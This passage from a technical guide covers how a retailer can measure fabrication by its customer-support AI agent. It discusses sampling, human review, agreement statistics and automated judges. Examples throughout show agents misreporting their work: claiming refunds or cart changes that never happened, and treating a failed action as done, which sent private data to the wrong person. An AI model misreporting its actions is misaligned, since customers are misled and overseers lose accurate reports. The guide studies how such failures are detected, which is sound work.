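where m is the number of answers per conversation and ρ the correlation between two answers from the same conversation. If ρ is 0, a fabrication in one answer makes another no more likely. If it is 1, the answers in a conversation are either all fabricated or all clean. With five answers and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The 1,000 answers are then worth about 556 independent ones, and the margin of error grows by √1.8, or about a third. A rate of 3% would have a margin of 1.4 points instead of 1.1.

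The effect can be much larger. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. The usual remedy is to calculate the error from whole groups. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this by drawing many new samples of whole groups from the original sample and measuring how much the result varies. Stoianov and colleagues did the same, treating each customer's conversations as one group. Such methods need enough groups, and *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, puts the usual minimum at about 50.

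Whether the retailer needs a correction depends on how it draws the sample. A random sample of 1,000 from a million conversations will rarely include the same customer twice, so the rate per conversation needs no correction. Similarly, a random sample of 1,000 from all the month's answers will rarely include two from the same conversation. But if all 1,000 conversations come from one Tuesday, they share that day's help pages, tool faults and model version. The retailer can't use one day's data to estimate how much the rate varies between days, so no formula can correct for that variation.

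## Human review as the reference

The retailer has drawn 1,000 conversations at random and now needs people to decide which ones contain a fabrication. It will later test the judge against their labels, so any labeling mistakes will affect the judge's measured accuracy and every estimate based on it.

### The review, step by step

Reviewers train before they start labelling. At T-Tech, Stoianov and colleagues used professional assessors who had completed a course on the subject area and passed an exam on examples with known answers. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) gave three annotators practice cases to label and discuss. All three then labelled the same 15 cases before dividing up the rest.

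The reviewer sees the whole conversation because the agent's last answer is rarely enough to judge it by. The evidence record appears beside the conversation, and each tool call appears at the point where it happened. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe test conversations with a coffee-ordering agent built by their company, Lumivate. In one, the customer asks for the total for a flat white, then asks how much caffeine it has and whether it is stronger than a latte, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. To check that the agent confirmed the right order at the right price, a reviewer has to go back three messages and look at the cart. The screen must also show the text as the customer saw it. T-Tech's assessors marked some answers wrong because the review software had corrupted the currency symbols.

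The written definition needs a list of borderline examples next to it, such as these:

| The agent writes | The evidence record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Your parcel should arrive on Thursday." | A tracking result of "label created" | Fabrication, despite the "should" |
| "You can return them until 14 June." | A purchase on 15 May and a 30-day limit | Supported by simple arithmetic |
| "I've cancelled your order." | A successful cancellation one minute after the message | Fabrication, because it wasn't yet true |
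| "Yes, you have a 20% discount." | Only the customer's word that someone promised it | Fabrication |

Other teams classify borderline cases differently. The annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, counted a wrong answer as an ordinary error rather than a hallucination if the model expressed uncertainty, so their rates would be lower than the retailer's for the same answers. Annotators may also refine their standards as they work, a problem that *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) calls "criteria drift". When the retailer's reviewers decide a new borderline case, they should add it to the list and recheck the earlier conversations it affects.

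Two people review each conversation independently, without seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdict. Having the software enforce this is safer than relying on instructions. In *DialFork* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026), 30 volunteers reviewed conversations in which a language model played the assistant, usually with a hidden instruction to depart from its procedure from some point on. The server withheld each piece of information until the volunteer had answered the question before it, and volunteers could not change earlier answers.

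The same study used decoys to catch people who say yes to everything. Volunteers confirmed the planted fault in 91% of conversations when the researchers described it correctly. They also confirmed faults that weren't there, in 8% of clean conversations and 45% of those with a different fault. Apparently, people who sense that something is wrong will accept a wrong account of what it is. The retailer can add its own decoys, some clean and some with a planted fabrication, as long as it excludes them when calculating the fabrication rate.

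In the last step, adjudication, a third person settles disagreements by going back to the evidence. A majority vote is a poor substitute because it can discard an error that only one person noticed. T-Tech had five assessors per item and kept an error category if at least three chose it, which happened for about 95% of items. That suits obvious errors, but if each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle fabrication, at least one will notice it 83% of the time and three or more only 16%.

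The retailer should therefore send every conversation that either reviewer flagged to the adjudicator, who must be willing to reject flags. In one of Lumivate's reviews, a verifier told to refute each finding confirmed 85 of 147 suspected problems and explicitly rejected 22. Including some conversations that both reviewers passed keeps the adjudicator from assuming that every conversation is faulty.

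### Who should review

Support staff know the policies and the systems, so they need little training as reviewers, but they are also likely to pass an unsupported statement because they know it's true. T-Tech's support-quality assessors checked answers against live back-office data instead of against the agent's evidence, and they overlooked cases where the agent had left out required information.

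Trained outside annotators lack this knowledge and are more likely to stick to the record, but they can misread a policy or a tool's output. A short qualification test isn't enough to prevent this. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked 108 error annotations by crowdworkers who had passed such a test and judged only 45.3% of the annotations correct.

Domain experts can recognise a dangerous statement that sounds reasonable to everyone else, but they disagree with one another. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers to medical questions and asked medical experts and professional fact-checkers to settle disputed passages. Two experts judging the same passage agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67%. The experts found an error that the fact-checkers didn't in 18% of passages, and the fact-checkers found one that the experts didn't in 9%.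 The experts relied on their training, while the fact-checkers looked for published evidence.

The retailer defines fabrication only by whether the record supports a claim, so trained annotators should do most of the reading. An experienced support employee can settle disagreements if they cite a passage or tool result for each decision. Claims about allergies or safety should go to someone who knows the product.

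### Time and cost

The time a review takes depends mostly on how much there is to check. Burdisso and colleagues' volunteers needed a median of 1.4 minutes per conversation, but they only had to compare each one with a short list of steps that stayed on the screen. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators took about 20 minutes per simulated retail support conversation to check every error a judge had flagged against the full record of messages and tool calls. For *TRAIL* (2025), experts spent 30 to 40 minutes on each record of an agent's work on research or programming tasks, and four rounds of verification brought the total to nearly two hours. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates the cost of this work at $38 per record, assuming a wage of $20 an hour.

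At the same wage, having two people read all 1,000 conversations would cost the retailer about $2,000 if each reading takes three minutes and $13,300 if it takes 20. A pilot of 50 conversations would show which figure is closer.

Many teams save money by having a second person read only part of the sample. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), one annotator labelled 900 answers and another relabelled 300 of them. That works when errors are common, as they were in that study, where 30% to 72% of answers contained one, depending on the dataset. A third of the retailer's sample would contain only about ten fabrications, too few to estimate how many a single reader misses.

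### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of conversations to which two reviewers give the same label. It is easy to get a high figure when errors are rare, since two people who passed everything unread would agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both reviewers assigned flags at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

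At Lumivate, two annotators independently labelled 80 test conversations after the company had removed all trace of its judge's output. They looked for defects of any kind, including fabrications such as phantom cart items but also broken rules. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Both passed 64, so they agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%. By chance, both would flag a conversation 15/80 × 9/80 = 2.1% of the time and both would pass it 65/80 × 71/80 = 72.1% of the time, so p_e is 74.2%. That gives

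κ = (0.90 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742) ≈ 0.61,

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.83.

Kappa also falls when errors become rarer, even if the reviewers are just as good. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of fabrications and correctly pass 96% of clean conversations, and make their mistakes independently. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 conversations:

| | Half contain a fabrication | 3% contain a fabrication |
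|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 321 | 21 |
| Only one flags | 198 | 84 |
| Neither flags | 481 | 895 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 92% |
| Agreement by chance | 51% | 88% |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Raw agreement rises while kappa halves. When fabrications are rare, reviewers agree mostly on clean conversations, where chance would produce nearly as much agreement, and false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. In an extreme case, Cecil and Freedman's first round of labelling, pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for varying numbers of reviewers, was only about 0.15.

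Burdisso and colleagues expected one answer to dominate, so they reported another measure, Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement in that case. AC1 has the opposite weakness to kappa, because it can be high even when reviewers never agree on a fabrication. If two reviewers each flag 30 of 1,000 conversations but never the same one, AC1 is 0.94 and kappa is slightly below zero. The retailer should publish the counts behind whichever measure it uses. In Lumivate's counts, 16 of the two annotators' 24 flags were on conversations that both had flagged.

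Agreement also depends on the evidence reviewers have. The annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* compared answers with verified ones and reached kappas of 0.94 to 0.98. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, annotators started from a reference answer but could consult other sources if it wasn't enough, and kappa was 0.81. Three trained annotators who labelled real users' conversations for *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reached only 0.59 on a version of kappa for more than two people. The tasks differed in other ways too, but a complete evidence record would probably improve agreement more than another day of training.

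### What careful reviewers miss

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. Lumivate examined the eight conversations on which its annotators disagreed and found that seven contained a real defect that one annotator had missed. Cecil and Freedman found the same pattern in 834 passages, most of which they had chosen because the first annotators disagreed with each other or with a language model. In 70% of comparisons, the first annotator had passed a passage that a medical expert considered wrong. In less than 3%, the first annotator had flagged a passage that the expert considered correct. People clearly missed far more errors than they invented, though the figures don't apply to ordinary text because these passages were suspect to begin with.

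Ecologists have a method for estimating what both reviewers missed. To count the fish in a lake, they catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. With reviewers, this capture-recapture estimate is

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both.

For Lumivate that is 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 conversations with a defect. The first annotator found 8 of the second's 9, which suggests a detection rate of about 89%, and the first annotator's total of 15 is 89% of 17. The second found 8 of the first's 15, or 53%. Together they found 16, so the estimate implies that both missed about one. The calculation treats every flag as correct, but one of the eight disagreements was apparently not a missed defect, and leaving it out lowers the estimate to 15 or 16.

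The method also assumes that the reviewers err independently, meaning that a defect one of them misses is no harder than average for the other to find. This is seldom quite true. If the 80 conversations had contained ten more defects that neither reviewer could recognise, the counts would still have been 15, 9 and 8, and the estimate would still have been 17 when the real number was 27. The estimate can also be too high. For example, if one reviewer concentrates on policies and the other on account data, they will find few of the same defects, which raises the estimate.

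Suppose one of the retailer's two reviewers finds fabrications in 27 of the 1,000 conversations and the other in 24, with 21 in common, and the adjudicator confirms them all. Together they have found 30, a rate of 3.0%, while the first alone would have reported 2.7% and the second 2.4%. The capture-recapture estimate of the total is 27 × 24 / 21, or about 31. The retailer should report 3.0% as its human-review rate and say that the true rate is probably somewhat higher.

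### Labels from staff at work

Support staff can also label answers as they work. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 support workers at Airbnb did this on more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each. For each case, a language model drafted two replies. The worker chose the better one, recorded whether they used it and why, rated the documents the model had drawn on, and listed any missing information. Each of the four steps took a median of one to two minutes.

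Reviewers who couldn't see these labels, and a language model, checked whether the labels were consistent with what the worker then told the customer. Agreement on the document ratings was 92%, compared with 44% under Airbnb's older method of labelling past cases separately. A worker who has just solved a problem knows which documents helped. Typical mistakes included marking a policy as irrelevant and then relying on it in the reply.

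A further test on about 2,000 cases compared labelling during the conversation with labelling afterwards. The timing made little difference for three of the steps, but for missing information, agreement was 76.5% during the conversation and 63.9% afterwards, probably because people soon forget what they had to look up.

The retailer can't calculate its fabrication rate from these labels. Airbnb's workers judged drafts before anyone sent them, whereas the retailer's agent answers customers directly, and staff see only the conversations it hands over. The retailer can still use the labels to find missing help pages. Zhao and colleagues also warn that workers may tire of the extra task.

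### Help from a language model

A language model can help find errors that people have overlooked. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), researchers used a model to suggest possible errors in summaries and checked each suggestion themselves. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had passed contained at least one error.

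Reviewers may anchor on the first answer they see, meaning that their own answers stay close to it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers who labelled the themes in quotes from community discussions. The workers' majority vote included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen when they worked without help, and 81% to 87% when they saw its suggestions first. Workers who saw suggestions also took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per quote instead of 54, though they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

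The suggestions also made the model look better. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the aided ones, although its own labels hadn't changed. Identifying themes is more subjective than checking whether a refund went through, so the effect may be weaker for fabrications. But a retailer would make the same mistake if it showed reviewers the judge's verdicts and then tested the judge against their labels.

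Some review software tries to reduce anchoring. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a screen that shows a model's suggested label but makes reviewers pick one themselves instead of clicking "approve", though seeing the suggestion can still influence them. Pisupati and colleagues reduced their annotators' work by having them review only what the judge flagged, but this can't reveal the fabrications the judge missed.

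The safest order is for both reviewers to finish and lock their labels before anyone looks at the judge's output. The adjudicator can then check the conversations that only the judge flagged. The retailer should add any fabrications found this way to its list of faults to fix, but store them separately from the blind labels. Adding them to the labels used to test the judge would bias the test in the judge's favor, because the reviewers' misses would be corrected only where the judge had flagged them, and fabrications that the judge also missed would stay hidden.

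## Automated ways to detect fabricated information

If two people review 1,000 of the retailer's conversations each month, software has to check the other 999,000. Companies can choose from six main kinds of automatic check, each of which needs different evidence and misses different errors.

The cost of automated detection depends on the price of the model that does the checking. Because prices vary widely and change often, the figures here are based on round numbers instead of any provider's list price. They use $2 per million tokens (words or parts of words) the model reads and $10 per million it writes. A typical conversation has five answers containing six claims and is 1,000 tokens long, and its evidence record adds 6,000 tokens.

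### Comparing the answer with the log

The cheapest check is ordinary code that uses search patterns to find every amount, date and order number in the agent's message, converts them to a standard format and looks for each one in the evidence record. The code also links phrases such as "I have refunded you" to the matching tool, and flags the message unless the agent had already called that tool successfully.

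Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, express the first rule as a formula:

∀ e ∈ ent(answer): e ∈ out(log)

One automated rule passes an answer only if every identifier, file path and number in it appears in some tool's output. Researchers applied this rule to 1,917 runs in which agents answered questions about software projects. It passed 20.9% of the answers, while a language-model judge with the same logs passed 6.4%. The rule is lenient partly because it always passes a refusal that contains no identifiers, file paths or numbers. It also ignores what the answer says about a number, so "you'll get $40 back" would pass if a tool's output listed $40 as the price of a pair of socks.

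A crude number check can also be too strict. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number absent from the tool results. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, only 24% of the answers withheld for this reason were to tasks the model got wrong without the monitor, although it got 56% of all tasks wrong. This was partly because the monitor mistook list numbering and parts of dates for unsupported facts. The retailer's code has to recognise these, and it should accept simple sums and date arithmetic.

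Gurram had more success with a rule that flags an answer if it reports a result or a completed action when no tool has returned anything. In 734 runs without a tool call, a language-model judge agreed with 96% of the rule's flags, but the rule found only 66% of the cases the judge flagged. Commercial models produced 469 of these runs. In 462 of them, the model wrote its request for a tool and its final answer in the same output, and the software accepted the answer without running the tool. The remedy in such cases is to change the software.

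*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a more elaborate check. The software that runs the tools writes a signed receipt for each call, recording the number of results and the main facts. The model can't forge a receipt because it never has the signing key. A program then compares the answer with the receipts. Basu tested this on 1,200 answers with planted errors of six kinds. Detection rates ranged from 78% for made-up web sources to 94% for tool calls that never happened. The check raised false alarms on 4% of 600 clean answers. Simple pattern matching caught 35% of the errors and had a false alarm rate of 8%.

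Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The system also relies partly on the model to label the source of each of its claims, which models did 85% to 92% of the time. The signatures add little for a retailer whose own software already writes the log, but storing counts and key facts in fixed fields would make them easier to compare.

Code is cheap enough to run on every conversation. Even at Basu's 12 milliseconds per answer, checking a million conversations would take one processor about 17 hours and cost a few dollars. But code can't check a sentence such as "we're happy to take back worn boots", which contains nothing a search pattern could match.

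### Checking one claim at a time

A language model can check an answer by splitting it into claims and looking for evidence for each. FActScore (2023) established this approach for long texts such as biographies, scoring each text by the share of its claims that a reference source supports. RAGAS (2024) assesses answers against the documents a system retrieved, so testers don't need a reference answer. Stoianov and colleagues built their claim checker for customer support on the same idea.

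The first step is to extract the claims. The prompt in *TriQua* (2026) gives the model the question and its context so it can understand the answer, but tells it to take claims only from the answer. The model keeps the statements that an outside fact-checker could verify and breaks them into single facts. Each claim must make sense by itself, so "they" becomes "the sale boots". Extraction seems fairly reliable. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 extracted claims, which found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that were unclear without their context.

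Next, the model compares each claim with the evidence. T-Tech's checker labels a claim as supported, partially supported or not found, and records where it found the support. It also checks whether questions have a basis in the record.

Checking each claim separately shows engineers which sentence is wrong and which document should have supported it. But the checker may approve a compound claim when it finds evidence for only part of it. For example, "you can return the boots and we'll pay the postage" might pass because the returns page supports the first half. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error and also found that checkers sometimes accepted outdated evidence. Splitting an answer into claims can also separate a claim from something the customer said earlier that makes it wrong.

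Under the price assumptions above, splitting a conversation into claims costs 0.7 cents and checking each claim costs 1.6 cents, so a conversation with six claims costs about 10 cents. Most of that is the cost of reading the same evidence six times. Checking all six claims in one call would reduce the total to about 3.5 cents.

### A judge that reads the whole answer

A whole-answer judge receives all its inputs at once. T-Tech's judge gets the conversation, the business rules, the tool descriptions, the tool results and the agent's final answer. Like the retailer's reviewers, it uses the conversation to understand the request but not as evidence for the answer.

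The instructions also affect the result. Biswas and Vernier, in *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, describe the judge sold by their company, Datadog. It is told to list every disagreement between the answer and the evidence, quote both, and classify the disagreement as a contradiction or an unsupported claim. It can also choose "agreement" if the quotations turn out to be consistent. The judge first reasons in free text, because a strict format can hinder reasoning. A smaller model then transfers the result to a form, and ordinary code turns the form into a verdict.

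On RAGTruth, a set of answers labelled by people, Datadog's method with GPT-4o had a precision of 79% and a sensitivity of 83%. Another company's prompt with the same model had a precision of 91% but a sensitivity of 68%. GPT-4o is an old model, but the comparison shows that changing the prompt alone can reduce false alarms while increasing missed errors, or the reverse.

The judges in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) return a reason and the shortest exact quotation containing the error, or "none" if they find no error. A program can then check that the quoted words appear in the answer. The prompt asks for only the first error, so the results can be used to measure the share of conversations affected but not to count fabricated claims.

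Using a different model as the judge can change the flag rate even more. T-Tech had four models judge the same answers from its final agent, using the same prompt. GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6%, GPT-5.2 9.5%, Kimi K3 1.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.7%. The highest rate was about six times the lowest, but all four models found fewer errors in this agent than in an earlier version.

This kind of judge reads about 8,000 tokens per conversation, including its instructions, and writes about 1,000. That costs 2.6 cents, roughly a quarter of the price of checking each claim separately.

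### One reply checked three ways

Suppose a customer writes on 12 May that she has worn her new sale boots on one walk and they pinch. She wants to return them and get her delivery charge back, and she also asks about her other order. The agent replies: "I've refunded your $4.95 delivery charge. You can return the boots until 9 June, and that refund will take five working days. Your other order, 88213, is out for delivery."

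The table shows plausible verdicts from each method. The first four claims are fabrications.

| Claim | Evidence record | Code | Claim checker | Whole-answer judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunded the $4.95 delivery charge | The refund tool returned an error | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| The customer can return the boots until 9 June | Purchase on 10 May; 30-day limit for unworn boots | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | Flag |
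| The refund for the boots will take five working days | Nothing about refund times | Pass (wrong) | Flag | Flag |
| The other order is number 88213 | The account lists 88231 | Flag | Flag | Pass (wrong) |
| That order is out for delivery | The tracking tool returned "out for delivery" | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The code correctly adds 30 days to the purchase date but doesn't take into account that the customer has worn the boots. The claim checker makes the same mistake because the claim it checks, "the customer can return the boots until 9 June", no longer mentions the walk. The code also misses "five working days" because its patterns match only digits. The whole-answer judge connects the walk with the word "unworn" but misses two swapped digits in a long record.

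All three methods count this conversation as containing a fabrication, so their mistakes don't affect the conversation rate. A method's mistakes would matter if it missed the only false statement in a conversation. If the return date were the only fabrication, for example, the judge alone would flag the conversation.

### Small classifiers

Some developers train small models solely to decide whether a text supports a claim. One recent model, FaithLens, has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and explains each verdict. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *FaithLens* that it outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 on average across 12 tests, at much lower cost.

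FaithLens first learned from examples in which a larger model judged claims from public datasets and explained its verdicts. The training set left out examples where the verdict was wrong or the explanation didn't make a small model more confident in the correct verdict, and the remaining examples were kept varied. FaithLens was then trained on further claims, with rewards for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a weaker model to the right answer.

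The 12 tests mostly involve ordinary text, such as summaries and retrieved passages, but much of a support agent's evidence is tool output. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, to mark the wrong words in answers based on either kind of evidence. They made most examples by slightly changing correct answers, so they knew exactly which words were wrong. On the output of software developers' tools, the model reached an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the much larger gpt-oss-120b without special training. On Wikipedia articles, the gap was smaller, at 0.82 to 0.66.

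Classifiers can fail badly on evidence unlike their training data. Kovács and colleagues tested four existing classifiers (HHEM, Lynx, Granite Guardian and MiniCheck) on answers containing program code. About half of the answers had a planted error, and the classifiers' precision was only 50% to 53%, hardly better than flagging every answer. A shop's order records aren't ordinary prose either, so the retailer should test a classifier on its own labelled conversations before relying on it.

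Published scores are a poor substitute for such a test. Belikova and Rykov (2026) show in *Mycelium* that the same detector output can score from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether annotators marked characters, words, names or whole sentences. They also warn against comparing scores for whole answers with scores for single claims.

Small classifiers are cheap because a company can run them on its own hardware. If running one costs 5 cents per million tokens, checking all of the retailer's conversations would cost about $350 a month.

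### Comparing several answers

If a company has no evidence record, it can ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT (2023) popularised this approach. The idea is that the answers will agree if the model has learned the fact and differ if it is guessing.

Semantic entropy measures the disagreement. A program groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates

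H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose the agent answers a question about refund times ten times, saying five working days in five answers, seven in three and ten in two. The entropy is about 1.49. If all ten answers say five days, it is zero.

But a score of zero doesn't mean the answer is correct. If the model has learned that most shops take five days, it may give that figure every time, even though this retailer takes ten. The method is therefore weakest against fabrications the model repeats, which reach the most customers. It can also raise false alarms when correct answers differ in wording or detail. In Basu's test, comparing two answers caught 45% of planted errors and flagged 12% of clean answers.

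Generating the extra answers is also expensive. Biswas and Vernier estimate that it often multiplies the original cost by five to ten. For the retailer, ten versions of each answer would cost about 75 cents per conversation, nearly 30 times as much as the judge. The test software must also give the agent the stored tool results instead of running the tools again, because rerunning them might refund the customer ten times.

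### Searching the web

Some of the agent's claims are about the outside world, such as whether a delivery firm is on strike or a boot's lining contains wool. A grader with web access can search for relevant pages and check the claim against them. OpenAI uses a grader of this kind for its factuality figures.

Basu describes software that opens every web address an answer cites, confirms that the page exists and compares its content with the answer. For important claims, the software also checks an independent source. These checks take 200 to 500 milliseconds and can fail if a site blocks the software or has changed the page.

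Web searches can't replace the evidence record, because under the reviewers' definition even a true claim counts as fabricated if it lacks support. A search can still show whether an unsupported claim is also false, which helps the retailer decide whether to contact the customer. The grader should not use the web to check the retailer's own policies, because it may find an old copy of the returns page or another shop's rules. If a search costs 1 cent and the grader reads 10,000 tokens of results, checking each claim costs a little over 3 cents.

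### Checking what the agent did

Any judge of an agent needs to see the tool results. In another of Gurram's experiments, software changed one detail in the agent's first tool call, for example requesting the weather in Manchester instead of London. This raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%, as measured by code that compared the answers with the correct tool results. When three language models judged the answers by vote, seeing only a short description of each task, the measured rise was just 2.5 percentage points. They marked about two-thirds of the answers wrong with or without the change.

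The experiment also shows that finding a value in the log isn't enough. An agent that looks up the wrong order will report a real delivery date for the wrong parcel, so the check must confirm that the tool call was for the right order. Even when the call is correct, the agent may distort or omit part of the result, which *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) calls a "perception hallucination".

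Many errors become visible only when the judge compares one turn of the conversation with another. For the cart, the retailer's software saves the contents before and after each message and applies a simple rule:

cart after = cart before + changes made by successful tool calls.

If the customer also uses the website during the chat, her own changes belong on the right-hand side. The software then compares the agent's words with the cart as it stood at that moment:

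| The agent writes | Successful tool call | Cart after the message | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've put the boots in your cart." | Add boots, $120 | Boots | Supported |
| "I've added the waterproofing spray too." | None | Boots | Action claimed but not done |
| "Your boots and spray come to $132." | None | Boots | Phantom item |

A judge that read only the messages would probably pass the third one, because it agrees with the second. Claims about refunds, addresses and bookings need the same comparison. *Agent-Diff* (2026), which tests agents by the changes they make to business software, distinguishes claiming an action that never took place from claiming success after an action failed. An engineer would look for the cause of the first in the model's behavior and the cause of the second in how the agent handles error messages.

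An agent can also go wrong by assuming that a failed action succeeded. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to send password notices to two colleagues, Mike and Mark. It failed to switch from Mike's chat to Mark's, assumed it had succeeded and sent Mark's information to Mike. The paper gives the judge different instructions for different risky situations. The retailer could add instructions for failed tool calls that ask the judge whether the agent admits the failure in its next message.

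The judge's form must also have a place to record such errors. Zhang and colleagues found that the judge at Lumivate could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. It wrote 114 notes describing faults in the cart or the order confirmation, and 113 of those conversations got a bad score for brand voice. The automatic pass-or-fail check didn't use these scores, so every conversation passed. The retailer should give its form a field for each of the five kinds of fabrication and calculate the flag rate from those fields.

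The form can also cover the agent's abilities. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) instructs its judge to check for false statements about what the agent can do, such as saying it can't cancel an order when it has a tool for that. A single failure in any turn gives the whole conversation a zero on that check, which matches how the retailer counts fabrications.

### A layered design and its cost

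No single method is both cheap and thorough, so the retailer combines them:

| Layer | Conversations a month | Cost per conversation | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks and cart comparison | All 1,000,000 | Under $0.0001 | Under $100 |
| Whole-answer judge | 100,000 chosen at random | $0.026 | $2,600 |
| Claim checker | About 5,200 that the judge flagged | $0.10 | About $530 |
| Two human reviewers | 1,000 chosen at random from the judge's 100,000 | $2.00–$13.30 | $2,000–$13,300 |

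The total is about $5,200 to $16,500 a month, excluding engineers' time, and most of the upper figure goes to paying people. If the judge's model cost five times as much, the total would rise by about $12,500.

The code checks run on every conversation because they cost almost nothing and can find individual customers who need help, such as those still waiting for a refund that failed. The claim checker runs only on flagged conversations, where it shows engineers which statement to investigate. After testing a small classifier, the retailer could run it on every conversation too, for another $350.

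So far, the retailer has run its judge on every conversation, which costs about $26,000 a month at the assumed prices. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would measure a flag rate of 5.16% to within about 0.14 percentage points, so spending the extra $23,400 would improve the measurement very little. However, the full run finds ten times as many individual cases, which may justify the expense for conversations about refunds or allergies. The retailer should keep any extra checks of this kind out of the random sample.

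The judge has to check some conversations that the code passed, and human reviewers have to check some that the judge passed, to find what the code and the judge miss. Drawing the human sample from the judge's sample also lets every human label be compared with the judge's verdict on the same conversation.

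## Testing the judge against people

The retailer's judge has also assessed the 1,000 conversations that the reviewers labelled. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the reviewers' labels shows how many fabrications it misses and how many clean conversations it flags.

### Develop, freeze, test

Testing requires two sets of labelled conversations. Engineers use the development set to improve the judge's instructions. They run the judge on this set, read the cases where it disagrees with the reviewers, and rewrite the instructions that caused the errors. The set doesn't have to be a random sample. Conversations with justified complaints are useful in it because they all contain a fabrication.

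Once revising the instructions stops improving the judge, the engineers freeze the model version, the instructions, the format of the evidence and, if the judge gives scores, the score threshold for flagging. They do this before running the judge on the test set, a random sample of ordinary conversations that were not used in development. If they change anything after seeing the results, that sample becomes a development set and the next test needs newly labeled conversations.

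Stoianov and colleagues describe these steps for one of T-Tech's judges, which decides whether an answer addresses the customer's request. They developed it on 276 labelled answers. In each round, a language model rewrote the judge's instructions using a sample of the judge's errors and the annotators' comments. The team kept the rewrite only if the judge's F1 score across all 276 answers improved, and made the last changes by hand. Sensitivity rose from 38% to 70% and precision from 75% to 81%.

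On 270 new answers from other versions of the agent, the finished judge had a sensitivity of 75% but a precision of only 65%. Its precision was lower than on the development set mainly because the new answers were harder to judge. The precision of the original instructions also fell, from 75% to 61%, so little of the drop came from fitting the finished instructions too closely to the development set. A test set should therefore come from the traffic that the judge will monitor.

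The retailer wrote its judge's instructions before the human review and hasn't changed them since, so it can use all 1,000 conversations as a test set. Suppose the results are these:

| | Reviewers found a fabrication | Reviewers found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 23 | 29 | 52 |
| Judge passed it | 7 | 941 | 948 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The judge's sensitivity is 23/30, or 77%, so it misses nearly a quarter of the fabrications. Its specificity is 941/970, or 97.0%. Its precision is 23/52, or 44%, so more than half of its flags are false alarms.

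With 970 clean conversations, the retailer has a fairly precise estimate of specificity, with a 95% interval of 95.7% to 97.9%. The sensitivity estimate is based on only 30 fabrications, and its interval runs from 59% to 88%. If the retailer keeps the judge unchanged and repeats the review for four months, it will have about 120 fabrications among 4,000 conversations. If the judge flags 90 of those fabrications and 116 of the 3,880 clean conversations, its sensitivity is 75%, with an interval of 67% to 82%, and its specificity is still 97.0%. Adding conversations from confirmed complaints would be quicker, but fabrications that customers notice are probably easier for the judge to detect, so the sensitivity estimate would be too high.

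People are just as hard to test when errors are rare. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, collected 4,418 chatbot answers about mental health, 87 of which contained a hallucination. When they tested 233 people on this kind of material, some scored zero because the answers they were given contained no errors.

### Why high agreement proves little

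The retailer's judge and its reviewers agree on 964 of the 1,000 conversations, or 96.4%. A program that passed every conversation would agree with the reviewers on 970, or 97.0%, but would find no fabrications. Kappa is 0.54 for the judge and 0 for the program. Fabrications make up only 3% of the sample, so if the judge's sensitivity fell from 77% to zero, raw agreement would drop by only 2.3 percentage points.

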